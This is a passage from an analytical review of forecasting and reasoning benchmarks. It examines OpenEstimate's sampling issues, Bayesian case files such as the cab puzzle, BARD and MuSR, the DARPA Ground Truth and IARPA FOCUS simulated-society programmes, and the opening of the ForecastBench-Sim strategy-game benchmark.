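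The clearest gain was on New York housing data from after the models' training, so memorised results can't explain it. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names and the description of the data, Claude gave the same uninformative prior every time, and Gemini's estimates were zero or close to it. The gain therefore depended on the models' general knowledge of subjects like housing.

The models' stated uncertainty was again unreliable. Depending on the problem, their ranges contained 10% to 100% of the true effects. Zou and Liu propose keeping the model's central estimate but letting the data determine how much weight it gets. When the central estimate was wrong, this reduced the harm, measured against a standard weak prior, to a quarter of what it had been. Asking the models repeatedly was no substitute, because their errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings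 and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers from Gemini was no more accurate than using one.

Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report the effect of each feature by itself, when the statistical model needed its effect with the other features held fixed. Models could make a similar mistake on *OpenEstimate*. Suppose adults with diabetes are 10 kg heavier than average and adults who take medication for depression are 5 kg heavier. If many people belong to both groups, some of the second difference is due to diabetes, and adding the two differences would count that part twice. Comparing errors on one-condition and three-condition questions would help to show whether models do this.

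### Chance in the hidden answers

Renda and colleagues acknowledge that their answers come from finite samples and may contain errors. Their filter could make this worse for small groups. Suppose 25 people in the survey meet conditions unrelated to weight, so the true average for such people is 82 kg, the same as for everyone. With a standard deviation of 22 kg, the standard error is 4.4 kg. The 25 people's average will differ from 82 kg by more than 4.4 kg about 32% of the time, and the group will then pass the filter. If the hidden answer were 88 kg, the benchmark would penalise a model for correctly estimating 82 kg. Requiring a gap of two standard errors would cut the chance of such a group passing to about 5%, and a larger minimum group size would make the errors smaller.

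The samples used for comparison have less of this problem because they come from the same records as the hidden answer. If those 25 people happen to be unusually heavy, a sample of five of them will tend to be heavy too. This makes the models look somewhat worse than they would if they were compared with a sample of five new people.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated survey responses with real ones. To limit sampling error, it ensures that each group it analyses has enough people, and it calculates the human answers from the full survey even when it tests models on only a small part of it.

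### Unusual groups and general knowledge

Random conditions protect against memorisation, but they also produce groups that few people would ask about. An investor might want to know how much companies in a particular market raise, but is unlikely to choose that market at random. Renda and colleagues' motivating example is an analyst who estimates the size of a new market, which also requires deciding what counts as the market and how it might change. Their questions define the group in advance and don't ask how it might change.

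A builder who has data that models haven't seen could choose more useful groups. Someone who wants to use a model for a particular task can also test it on cases of that exact task with known answers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes this approach to estimating what share of the world's population could answer various test questions. The paper first has a model predict a whole sample's success rate, which is already known, from that of one subgroup. It then uses the same method to estimate the unknown rate for the world population. Even then, the world's population may differ from the sample in ways that the check can't detect.

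General knowledge probably accounts for much of a model's score. A model that knows the average weight of American adults can get fairly close on many of the weight questions by giving that average and ignoring the conditions. In the example with a hidden answer of 93 kg, the overall average of 82 kg would be a worse estimate than a typical five-person sample, but it would be a better one if the hidden answer were 87 kg. Scoring the overall average as if it were a model's answer would show how much the models gain from thinking about the particular group. The baselines that Renda and colleagues use can't show this because they are all samples from the group itself.

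Renda and colleagues intend models to use general knowledge, and argue that a model with a strong grasp of a field should be able to reason from related facts, such as how the prevalence of diabetes changes with age, to a group it has never read about. That is a reasonable defence of the questions, but a low score could mean that the model reasoned badly or that it didn't know the facts. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which also takes its questions from large datasets on the US population, concludes that the models it tested lacked this kind of statistical knowledge.

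The protection against memorisation also assumes that the model can draw only on its training. Renda and colleagues tested models without search, and note that some answers may still have leaked into training data. A current system that can access the internet and run programs could download the health survey, filter it and calculate the average, so the question would test its skill at data analysis instead of its judgement.

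*OpenEstimate* collects a model's estimate only once, before the model has seen any evidence about the group. When Renda and colleagues combine that estimate with a sample, they use a formula rather than asking the model to update it. A model could therefore score well even if it can't correctly revise its beliefs given new evidence.

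## Written case files generated from a known probability model

Written case files, in which the builder makes up the evidence to fit a probability model, can test how well someone revises a belief as evidence arrives.

Psychologists have long used short puzzles of this type. In a famous one, reprinted in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. The probability that it really was blue is

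0.15 × 0.8 ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41.

Most people give a different answer, typically because they neglect how rare blue cabs are. But the puzzle lists every number the solver needs, so anyone who knows the formula can solve it. In a longer case file, the reader also has to work out which facts matter and how they connect.

### A case with two witnesses

Suppose someone building a case file wants analysts to judge whether a site is a weapons laboratory. They will have to infer this from what witnesses report. She decides that 20% of sites like this one are weapons laboratories. Each of two witnesses reports a weapons laboratory with probability 0.8 if the site is one and 0.2 if it isn't. In this case, both report that it is.

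Before any reports, the odds that the site is a weapons laboratory are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A positive report is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the site is a weapons laboratory as if it is not, so the first report multiplies the odds by 4 and makes them even, a probability of 0.5. If the second witness made her own observations, her report multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. But if she only repeats whatever the first witness says, the probability stays at 0.5.

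The builder then has to turn the model into prose. She can present the probabilities as track records: inspectors found weapons work at 2 of the last 10 similar sites, and each witness has been right about 8 sites in 10. The relationship between the witnesses needs a subtler clue. The witnesses might be a delivery driver and a clerk who both describe six test chambers. In the version where the clerk is repeating the driver's account, an entry log shows that the clerk has never been inside the building, and a phone record shows that she called the driver just before making her statement. In the other version, the log shows that the clerk visited on a different day from the driver, and there is no sign that the two have ever been in contact. An analyst who counts the witnesses without checking whether their accounts are independent will answer 0.8 in both versions.

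This mistake is common. The experiments in *Shared Evidence* found that when people update their beliefs, they don't account for whether several reports rely on the same evidence.

### The BARD experiments

The intelligence research agency IARPA funded much of the work on problems like these through CREATE, a programme that paid four university teams to develop software to help analysts reason better. One team produced BARD, which guides a small group of non-specialists through building a Bayesian network. Members first work alone, then see each other's anonymous work and revise their own, and the group submits a written report. To test whether BARD helped, the team needed realistic problems with answers nobody would dispute.

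*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) used three such problems. The easiest, Smoking and Cancer, resembles exercises from introductory AI courses. Kernel Error involves *explaining away*, in which confirming one cause of the evidence makes another cause less likely. If the lawn is wet, the sprinkler may have been on, but this becomes less likely once you learn that it rained. People tend to adjust too little in such cases, as the study *Explaining away* also found. Cyberattack involves evidence from sources that aren't independent, like the repeated report above. Kernel Error and Cyberattack each had a second part a week later, with new evidence and questions.

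The researchers randomly assigned 256 people to two groups. In one group, 198 people formed 25 teams that used BARD. In the other, 58 people worked alone with Google's office software, which IARPA considered close to normal practice for analysts. These 58 also received training in pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve all three problems.

Markers gave a point for each correct answer and for each observation that a sound justification should include, such as that one source is more reliable than another. These are the average shares of the available points:

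| Problem | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 27% | 57% |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 23% | 47% |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 18% | 62% |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% |

Korb and colleagues measured the size of the benefit with *Glass's Δ*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the group without BARD. Glass's Δ was 1.6 for Smoking and Cancer, 2.2 for Kernel Error and 1.4 for Cyberattack. IARPA's target for this stage of the programme was 0.25 on a similar measure.

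About half the participants in each group dropped out. Korb and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely to explain BARD's advantage, since the advantage did not grow as more people left. An independent test would be more convincing, but IARPA's own trial of the four CREATE systems lost so many unpaid volunteers that it ended early without useful results.

The teams had both the software and each other's help, so this experiment can't show how much the software contributed. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) removed the group features and had 59 people work alone in a laboratory. They used Kernel Error, Cyberattack and a third problem, Black Site, in which a piece of evidence can make both a theory and its main rival more likely. People with the software earned 48% of the points and people with a blank Word document earned 32% (Glass's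 Δ = 0.85). On the probability questions alone, the scores were 48% and 20% (Δ = 1.62), so the low scores without the software weren't only due to people leaving things out of their justifications.

Both experiments show that software for building Bayesian networks helps people solve problems designed around Bayesian networks. It is less clear how much the software would help with real intelligence work. Korb and colleagues put exact probabilities in the problem statements so that the correct answers would be uncontroversial. Participants had to understand how the pieces of evidence were related and combine them correctly, but didn't have to judge how reliable a source was. Analysts rarely have exact probabilities, and if their estimates are poor, even a perfect calculation will give a poor answer. Korb and colleagues say future problems should require participants to estimate the probabilities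 themselves.

### Murder mysteries from a reasoning tree

Writing each case by hand is slow. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to generate the 756 problems in *MuSR*, which have stories of up to about 1,000 words. The answer to each problem is a single correct choice rather than a probability, and a program can work it out from a short list of underlying facts.

For a murder mystery, the program creates two suspects and randomly makes one the murderer. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has only two of these, plus a suspicious trait unrelated to the crime. GPT-4 then expands each fact into a *reasoning tree*, replacing it with more specific facts that together imply it. Some of these go into the story, and others are common knowledge the reader must supply. Finally, GPT-4 writes a chapter about each suspect.

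In one story, someone kills Mack with a nunchaku, a martial arts weapon, at a bungee-jumping site. Mack had ridiculed Ana's religion, and the two shared a car that morning. She nervously cleans the car while a detective questions her. Mackenzie was at the site, resented losing the team captaincy to Mack, and had bought nunchaku a week earlier. The answer is Mackenzie, because nothing connects Ana with the weapon.

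Sprague and colleagues also generated stories in which people move objects around, sometimes unseen by others. The reader has to work out where a particular character would look for an object. In a third type of problem, the reader assigns three people to two tasks using hints about their skills and how well they get on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The human figures are for the majority vote of three people on samples of 34 to 40 problems.

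| Type of story | Chance | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a solved example | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 50.0 | 80.4 | 86.0 | 94.1 |
| Moved objects | 24.6 | 60.9 | 72.3 | 95.0 |
| Team assignments | 33.3 | 68.4 | 88.4 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Newer models may also have seen the published stories in training. Sprague and colleagues designed the method so that a builder can address either problem by generating new stories, with longer chains of reasoning if necessary.

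As with BARD, leaving the calculation to software helped. GPT-4's score rose from 68.4% to 77.2% when it translated the team stories into numerical ratings and wrote a program to find the best assignment.

### Clues that reveal too much or too little

Turning a model into prose can give the answer away. A writer who knows that the clerk is repeating gossip might make her sound foolish, or a story generator might write more about the murderer than about the other suspect. Sprague and colleagues tested for this with simple rules that ignore the meaning of the story. Choosing the suspect with the longer chapter was right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Choosing the location that a story mentions most often was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 24.6% by chance, so those stories contained a weak giveaway. The researchers also rejected facts that contained revealing words such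 as "motive". Such checks find only the giveaways that someone thinks to look for. A builder could also delete the decisive clues and check whether readers still do better than chance.

The opposite problem is a story that doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The swimmer's case described by Nicholson and colleagues has this fault. The final 49% probability that she cheated depends on how often her medicine makes a clean athlete test positive. Their network uses 10%, but the printed problem doesn't include a figure. Other values give very different answers:

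| Chance that a clean athlete on the medicine tests positive | Probability that the swimmer cheated |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 4% |

A reader who answered 4% or 80% might have reasoned well. The problem also asks whether officials should ban the swimmer, and a ban requires a probability of at least 98%. The answer is no, because the probability was only about 96% even before the medicine came up. Builders can avoid some underdetermined questions by asking for a decision that is the same under any reasonable reading of the evidence.

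The two-witness case could also leave too much open. Suppose the clues about the clerk are so faint that a reader initially thinks she is as likely to be repeating the driver's account as giving her own. Witnesses agree more often when one is repeating the other, so their agreement raises the probability of repetition from a half to two-thirds. The correct answer for this reader is

⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.6.

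If the builder's key says 0.5, the reader will lose marks because the clues were faint, even though she reasoned correctly.

Sprague and colleagues checked the stories mainly by having people solve a sample of them. If careful readers nearly always reach the intended answer, the stories probably contain enough information. The researchers also found that GPT-4 left out about a third of the necessary facts when it wrote a whole murder mystery at once, but only 7% when it wrote one chapter at a time. For the team stories, they required the best assignment to beat every other by at least two points, so that a slightly different reading of someone's skills wouldn't change the answer.

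These safeguards make the answer key more reliable but limit what the test can measure. Requiring a clear winner excludes close decisions, which often need the most judgement. Checking the answers with human readers works only for problems people can solve reliably. On harder cases, their disagreement wouldn't show whether the story was faulty or just difficult.

### Disputed assumptions

Even when a case file includes every number, the computed probability is correct only if the model's assumptions are correct. The published figures for the swimmer's case are calculated as if errors in her two samples were independent. But if the medicine she had taken caused a false positive in one sample, it would probably do so in the other. If the second result always matched the first for athletes on this medicine, the probability that she cheated would be 9% instead of 49%. A reader who noticed this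 would arguably have a better answer than the answer key.

The probability that a witness is right can be uncertain too. *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the cab puzzle in which the 80% figure comes from a test where the witness was right four times out of five. Five trials are weak evidence of his accuracy, and his claim to have seen a rare blue cab is a reason to trust him less. If every level of accuracy was equally likely before the test, his expected accuracy is 71% after it and 66% after he says the cab was blue. The probability that the cab was blue is then 31%, compared with 41% in the original puzzle.

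Influence between witnesses is harder to model because it is often partial. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, studied a case in which two experts investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Each is wrong 20% of the time when working alone, but one may have read the other's report before writing her own. In their worked example, they assumed that reading a correct report would halve her error rate and reading an incorrect one would double it, though they acknowledge that the right adjustment is an open question. Under the same assumption, the answer in the weapons laboratory case would be 0.69, between the 0.5 for pure repetition and the 0.8 for independence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, still describe the available solutions as partial.

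MuSR's murder mysteries don't use probabilities, but they assume that only the murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity. Real investigators can't assume this. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the mysteries when the instructions only asked it to reason step by step, and 80.4% when they also explained this rule. Some of its original errors may have come from not knowing the rule.

Stating every assumption, as Korb and colleagues did with their probabilities, prevents most disputes but also removes some of the judgement the test is supposed to measure. Pilditch and colleagues instead asked each of their 200 participants how reading the other report would change the expert's error rate, and built a separate network from each person's answers. They then asked whether the support for sabotage was stronger if the expert had read the other report, stronger if she hadn't, or the same either way. Judged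 by their own estimates, 46% of participants answered correctly when the two experts agreed, and 36% when they disagreed, which is close to the 33% expected from guessing. Like the consistency checks proposed by Fluri and colleagues, this method can reveal errors in reasoning but can't show whether the estimates themselves are sensible.

A builder can also give the same reader both versions of a case and score the difference between the answers. In the weapons laboratory case, reasonable readers might disagree about exactly how much the clerk's phone call to the driver matters. But they should all find the two matching reports less convincing when she has never been inside the building than when she has made her own visit.

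## Human experts tested in simulated societies: the DARPA Ground Truth and IARPA FOCUS programmes

The builder of a case file gives the reader all the evidence. In real work, social scientists and intelligence analysts have to decide what to look for, whom to ask and which experiments to run. A simulated society can test these decisions too, because researchers can choose how to investigate it and someone else knows how it works.

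In 2017 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme called Ground Truth. C4ISRNET (2017) reported that one group of researchers would build simulated societies whose rules only they knew, and another group would try to discover those rules. Nobody can fully check a social scientist's explanation of behaviour in a real society, because nobody knows all the causes, but researchers can check an explanation of a simulated society against the program that runs it.

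### Builders, researchers and three tests

Four teams each built a simulated society. According to *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview* (Naugle, 2020), George Mason University simulated city life, the defence contractor Raytheon BBN simulated finance and government, the University of Southern California simulated a population facing hurricanes, and Wright State Research Institute simulated a political conflict. The teams tried to make these societies plausible without copying any real one.

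Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, studied all four societies without knowing who had built them. Evaluators at Sandia National Laboratories relayed every message between builders and researchers so that the builders couldn't give the rules away.

The programme had three rounds, called challenges, over 30 months. At the start of each, the researchers received a description of the society and some sample data. They could then ask questions and request more data, such as a survey of the simulated people or an experiment on them. The builders carried out each request in the simulation and returned the results.

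Each challenge had three tests. In the *explain* test, researchers drew a diagram of what causes what in the society. In the *predict* test, they forecast what would happen next, sometimes after a hypothetical change, as in the intervention questions Li and colleagues put to language models. In the *prescribe* test, they chose actions to achieve a stated goal, such as reducing casualties.

### A society of groups, contests and elections

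*Groups, governance, and greed* (Rager, Leung and colleagues, 2021) describes ACCESS, the Raytheon society. By the last challenge it had 10,000 simulated people, 50 neighbourhoods and 153 groups. People earn money, meet friends and volunteer for the groups they join. Every few days two groups compete and the losers pay the winners. Every 30 days people vote on policies that can change how the contests work.

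The builders told the researchers some basic facts at the start. Nobody is born, dies or falls ill, and people neither live in families nor move house. There are no weekends, and the weather hardly changes. The researchers had to discover the causal rules, which included the following:

- A person's happiness drifts back towards a baseline after good or bad events. It also changes with recent gains or losses of money, and rises if the person belongs to enough groups.
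- People compare their wealth with that of others only when their happiness is below a threshold.
- The more cohesive group wins a contest, unless a policy in force changes the scores.
- People who vote follow the recommendations of their favourite group.
- People who stay unhappy for long enough change how much they value money and relationships.

Some of these rules are easy to miss. A researcher who surveyed mostly contented people would find no sign that they compared their wealth with others', and might conclude that nobody in this society did. To discover the rule, she would have to think of looking at unhappy people separately.

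Rager and colleagues also made the data realistically poor in the first challenge. Simulated people became less likely to answer surveys over time, understated their age and exaggerated their wealth. Some variables had no effect on anything. The researchers found these obstacles so difficult that the builders later removed them.

Experiments were easier than in real life. Researchers could have a person leave a group, change someone's wealth or decide who won a contest. ACCESS produces the same history whenever it starts from the same settings and the same *random seed*, the number that determines its random choices. An experimenter can therefore compare two histories that were identical until the change.

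The prediction questions included how much wealth person 96 would have on day 1100, and how happy person 18 would be on day 1100 after leaving two groups on day 1001. The prescription questions included which group person 14 should join to be happiest on day 1200, and how much the richest 10% should give the poorest 10% to maximise average happiness. Rager and colleagues found the answers by running the simulation once for each prediction question and once for each option in a prescription question.

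An answer key based on only one run could depend on luck. Suppose joining group A would make person 14 happiest in 60% of possible histories, and joining group B in the other 40%. A is the better recommendation, but a key based on a single history would list B 40% of the time. Reusing the random seed may not help, because in many simulations a small change alters the order in which the program uses its random numbers, so unrelated events turn out differently too. Running each option many times, as Lee and colleagues suggest for their strategy game, would reduce the problem.

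### How the evaluators scored a causal diagram

A causal diagram in the explain test consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the simulation uses the first directly when it calculates the second. For example, a simplified fragment of ACCESS has four variables and four arrows:

- cost of living → wealth
- wealth → happiness
- number of groups → happiness
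- happiness → number of groups

The last arrow is there because happier people are more willing to join groups. A research team might notice that people are less happy in expensive neighbourhoods and after losing money. It might then submit three variables, cost of living, wealth and happiness, with arrows from the first two to happiness.

The evaluators calculated *precision*, the share of submitted items that were correct, and *recall*, the share of true items that the team found. All three of this team's variables exist, so its precision for variables is 100%. Its recall is 75% because it missed the fourth, the number of groups. Only one of its two arrows is correct, so its precision for arrows is 50%. The wrong arrow runs directly from the cost of living to happiness, but the cost of living affects happiness only through wealth. The team found one of the four true arrows, for a recall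 of 25%, and it could not have found two of the others because they involve the variable it missed.

The full ACCESS diagram in the last challenge had 45 variables and 144 arrows. Researchers didn't know the builders' names for the variables, so Rager and colleagues used the researchers' descriptions to match the submitted diagrams to the true one by hand. They acknowledge that this involved subjective interpretation. The score therefore depended on a human judgement about what the researchers meant, even though the rules of the society were known exactly. If a team had submitted "social life", for instance, someone would have had to decide whether it meant the number of groups, the strength of friendships or neither.

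*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the Chicago team, points out another limitation. Every correct item counted about equally, however important it was. A team that found only the ten strongest causes of happiness would have had very low recall, even though it might have understood happiness well.

### Results of the tests

Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues published the evaluators' scores in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (2022). The table gives the scores for the last challenge, with Chicago's first and Johns Hopkins's second. The columns for variables and arrows show recall. The other two show the share of answers within a range the evaluators considered acceptable.

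| Society | Variables found | Arrows found | Predictions | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City life | 45%, 42% | 17%, 15% | 32%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| ACCESS | 47%, 58% | 15%, 15% | 50%, 75% | 33%, 83% |
| Hurricanes | 30%, 30% | 7%, 16% | 44%, 31% | 83%, 66% |
| Political conflict | 13%, 33% | 11%, 13% | Not scored | Not scored |

A problem with the conflict simulation prevented the evaluators from scoring its predictions and prescriptions. In the other societies, the teams' explanations were far from complete. Even in ACCESS, each team found only 15% of the arrows, or about 22 of 144. Most of the arrows the teams submitted were also wrong, with precision between 2% and 34% across the four societies.

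The predictions and prescriptions are harder to interpret. Each society had its own questions, so Naugle and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between societies. The scores also don't show how well someone would have done by guessing. Some of the tests were probably short. Allowing for rounding, all the ACCESS prescription scores across the three challenges are multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were only six questions. If so, the gap between 33% and 83% is only three correct answers, which could easily be luck.

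In the city simulation, both teams got all the prescriptions right while missing most of the arrows and about 70% of the predictions. A task from the second challenge helps explain how. The researchers had to choose the 200 people who would have the most friendships with each other after everyone else was removed from the city. A random choice gave an average of 5.05 friends each. Graziul and colleagues tried a selection that matched the population's mix of ages, education and incomes, which gave 6.15. They got 15.04 by choosing clusters of homes whose residents already had many friends. Their final submission, which used the same approach, gave 14.10.

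This was a good policy, and the researchers could find it without knowing how friendships form. They could test four selections in the simulation before submitting a final one, which real policymakers can rarely do. A high score on this task is therefore partly evidence that someone can learn from quick feedback.

### Complexity, causal understanding and data

Naugle and colleagues expected researchers to do worse in more complex societies, and better when they understood the causes or had more data. They found some evidence that complexity and causal understanding affected performance, but none that having more data did. The details are less clear than this summary suggests.

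Contrary to expectation, the researchers made better predictions where the causal diagram was more interconnected. A measure of this interconnectedness accounted for 30% of the variation in prediction scores. This doesn't show that complex societies are easier to predict, because the societies became more complex in the last challenge, when the researchers also had more experience and much more data. In ACCESS, the number of arrows rose from 80 to 144 between the first and last challenges, while the share of correct predictions rose from 14% for both teams to 50% for one and 75% for the other.

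Causal understanding, as measured by the explain test, accounted on its own for only 1% of the variation in prediction scores and 9% in prescription scores. It seemed to matter much more in combination with other factors. A statistical model that also included two measures of complexity and the number of simulated people accounted for 66% of the variation in prescription scores.

This evidence is weak, and Naugle and colleagues acknowledge that they had "little statistical power". Two teams took the predict and prescribe tests in three scored societies and three challenges, which gives 18 scores for each test. To explain these scores, they considered 22 possible factors. With more factors than scores, a search for the best combination is likely to find one that fits well even if none of the factors matters. The evaluators penalised models with more factors, which reduces this problem but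 doesn't remove it. The scores also weren't independent, since they came from the same teams and closely related societies.

Even with more scores, the programme would have been a poor test of whether causal understanding is useful. The researchers told the evaluators that they had largely ignored what they learned in the explain test when making predictions and prescriptions. Graziul and colleagues describe the three tests as only loosely related. A forecaster can often extend a pattern in the data without knowing its cause, and a policymaker only needs to know which of the available actions works best.

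The evidence on whether more data helps is also mixed. In the first challenge, a third research team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, made a more direct comparison by applying its own methods to the data that each of the other teams had collected, then to everything the simulations had produced. In the hurricane society, it found 41% of the variables with Chicago's data, 31% with Johns Hopkins's and 74% with the complete data. In ACCESS, its scores fell when it used the complete data. More data can make a researcher's task harder if most of it is irrelevant, and the evaluators measured the quantity of data, such as the number of bytes or requests, rather than its relevance.

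Graziul and colleagues say that their team improved over time and with additional data. The team also had more practice by then, so its experience can't settle the question.

### Not knowing what there was to measure

The greatest difficulty for Graziul and colleagues was the lack of a *shared ontology* with the builders, meaning an agreed set of concepts for what exists in a society and how those things are related. They could request almost any data, but first had to think of what to request and describe it in words the builders would understand in the same way.

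Familiar words often misled the researchers. The city simulation had a variable called "has Child", and they inferred from it that the society contained families. The variable meant only that a person had higher expenses. The builders later renamed some variables to prevent such mistakes.

Graziul and colleagues also overlooked things that seemed too obvious to investigate. The city simulation had a separate process for eating, which turned out to be crucial for how disease spread. They never discovered it because they thought they already understood eating from other data on people's behaviour. More data on the variables they already had would not have led them to ask about it.

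Sometimes the researchers had the right concept but the wrong mechanism. Geographers had built the simulated city so that people chose places that suited them and became friends with those they met there. The researchers noticed that friends tended to be similar and assumed that people looked for friends like themselves, a standard idea in sociology. Both explanations fit the same friendships, but they can give different answers about policy. Closing a popular café would lead to fewer friendships among its customers if people befriend those they meet there, but would have little effect on who became friends if people seek out others like themselves.

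The Chicago team struggled most with the conflict simulation. They assumed that each person pursued stable goals, but people's goals shifted in response to their experiences and to an environment that others were also changing. Graziul and colleagues found this fairly intuitive once someone had explained it, and believe that interviews with the inhabitants would have revealed it. But the simulated people had no inner life to describe. The researchers also wanted to observe daily life as an anthropologist would, noticing for instance whether a room has a clock on the wall. The city simulation had no such details, because people "knew" the time.

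Experiments didn't solve the problem, because a useful experiment changes one important factor and holds the others constant, so the experimenter must already have some idea which factors are important. Graziul and colleagues had such an idea only near the end of the programme. They had also invited outsiders to help through TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, and 686 people registered. The outsiders suggested many possible causes, including boredom, bullying and volcanic eruptions. This widened the search but didn't show which causes were worth pursuing.

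This is one team's account of its own difficulties, written after the programme, so it may partly be an excuse for a poor performance. The scores suggest that the conflict simulation was hard but not impossible to understand. In the first challenge, Chicago found 7% of its variables and no arrows, while Johns Hopkins found 47% of the variables and 27% of the arrows. When the Pacific Northwest team analysed the data that Johns Hopkins had collected, it found only 7% of the variables and no arrows. Johns Hopkins may have succeeded because of how it interpreted the data, or because of what it learned while deciding what to collect. One comparison isn't enough to tell which, and differences in how the teams described their variables may also have affected the scores.

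Open-ended questions in real life also don't come with a list of variables to consider. A government that wants to know whether a peace agreement will last must decide whether to study the leaders' promises, the price of food or the mood of junior officers. With most constructed questions, the answerer doesn't have to make this decision. *OpenEstimate* specifies the group and the quantity to estimate, and a case file contains a limited number of facts, most of them included for a reason. Someone could do well on both and still be poor at working out what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

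Ground Truth tested this skill in a somewhat unnatural way. Social scientists normally share much more with the people they study than the researchers shared with these simulated societies. They know what hunger is and can usually assume that a child has parents. In an invented society, such knowledge can be a handicap, and a good score may depend on guessing how a programmer would have simplified the world. For example, Graziul and colleagues used an advanced neural network to model the spread of disease through the city's social networks, but it did worse than a simple textbook model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The researchers later learned that the builders had used a similar textbook model to create the disease.

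The programme also eased its limits on data, the difficulty that most resembled real research. Naugle's overview reports that these limits caused "substantial frustration" in the first challenge. The evaluators relaxed them in the second, and in the third they gave researchers full data for the predict and prescribe tests. This made the tests more manageable, but researchers had less need to decide what evidence to collect.

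### FOCUS and histories that cannot be rerun

Analysts also need to judge what would have happened if someone had acted differently. After an intelligence failure, for example, they might conclude that checking their assumptions more carefully would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* calls such claims *counterfactual forecasts* and notes that they are very often the basis for lessons learned, so a wrong forecast leads to a wrong lesson.

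FOCUS was a programme to develop and test better methods for making these forecasts. IARPA planned to start it in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations because, unlike real history, simulations can be rerun.

The builder of a simulation can rerun events to find out what would probably have happened if something had been different. Suppose a simulated government falls on turn 80 after a famine, and an analyst has to estimate the probability that it would have survived if it had bought grain on turn 60. The builder returns to turn 60, adds the purchase and runs the simulation 200 times with different random seeds. The government survives 140 times, so the correct probability is about 70%, and the builder can score the analyst's estimate against it.

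The builder can then run the simulation 200 times from turn 60 *without* the purchase. Suppose the government survives in 120 of those runs, or 60%. It was unlucky to fall in the original history, and buying grain would have raised its chance of survival by only 10 percentage points. Someone who knew only that the government had fallen might have thought the purchase mattered much more.

These runs show what would usually happen from turn 60 onwards. An analyst looking back also knows what did happen. If a drought began on turn 70 and had nothing to do with the grain purchase, she should assume that it would have happened anyway. To score this judgement, the builder would have to keep the drought in every run. A counterfactual question therefore has a clear answer only when the builder has decided which later events stay the same.

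Results from FOCUS are much harder to find than those from Ground Truth, whose participants published their scores and methods in a special issue of a journal. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes one FOCUS project, a $4.5 million effort with several American universities to help analysts reason about multiple possible paths. It is a funding announcement and does not report whether the method worked. FOCUS is a useful example of how to build such a test, but it provides little evidence on how well people make counterfactual forecasts or whether training improves them.

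In a counterfactual forecasting competition, small teams analysed simulated games. Combining several judgements from each team member worked better than other ways of forming a team answer, including giving more weight to members who had performed well. People's repeated judgements may therefore contain more independent information than the repeated answers of the language models that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, although the tasks were very different.

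The political scientist Ian Lustick has proposed a more ambitious use of simulation. He argues that it can supply the alternative histories missing from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of how experts reason about counterfactuals. Without those histories, researchers can show that an expert's claims about what might have happened are inconsistent or biased, but not whether they are true. A simulation can produce thousands of histories, so researchers can count how often each outcome occurs.

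Those histories are only as good as the rules that produce them. Suppose an expert believes that the First World War would have happened even without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but a simulation of Europe in 1914 leads to war in only 20% of runs without it. The expert could be wrong, or the simulation could underestimate how much the great powers wanted a war. Another modeller with different assumptions might get 80%. FOCUS avoided this dispute by asking people about the simulated world, where the simulation determines the answer. But an analyst's score then shows how well she understands that world, and whether the same methods would help her with a real one still has to be tested.

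## Forecasting the future of a strategy game: ForecastBench-Sim

FOCUS tested people's forecasts about simulated worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim*, released in June 2026 by Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, puts similar questions to language models. The forecaster has to predict from a single document about each world, whereas the Ground Truth researchers could request surveys and experiments.

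### From a saved game to a scored forecast

Lee and colleagues build questions by letting computer-controlled civilisations play Freeciv against each other for 60 turns and then saving the game. A program converts the saved game into a *world report*, and the forecaster answers questions about the game at every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. The game then continues from the save, without the forecaster seeing it, and a program extracts the answers from it and scores the forecasts. Each game is newly generated, so no model can have read about its outcome.

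One world report has about 300 lines of tables and six maps. It describes five civilisations, of which Komi is the largest, with 19 cities and 261 gold at turn 60. The Lippians are smaller but growing, and the Uyghurs have one small area in the south. The Tongans and the Swiss have no territory left, although the Swiss have 455 gold, more than anyone else. The tables show each quantity at five-turn intervals, and a log lists events such as when civilisations found cities or discover technologies.

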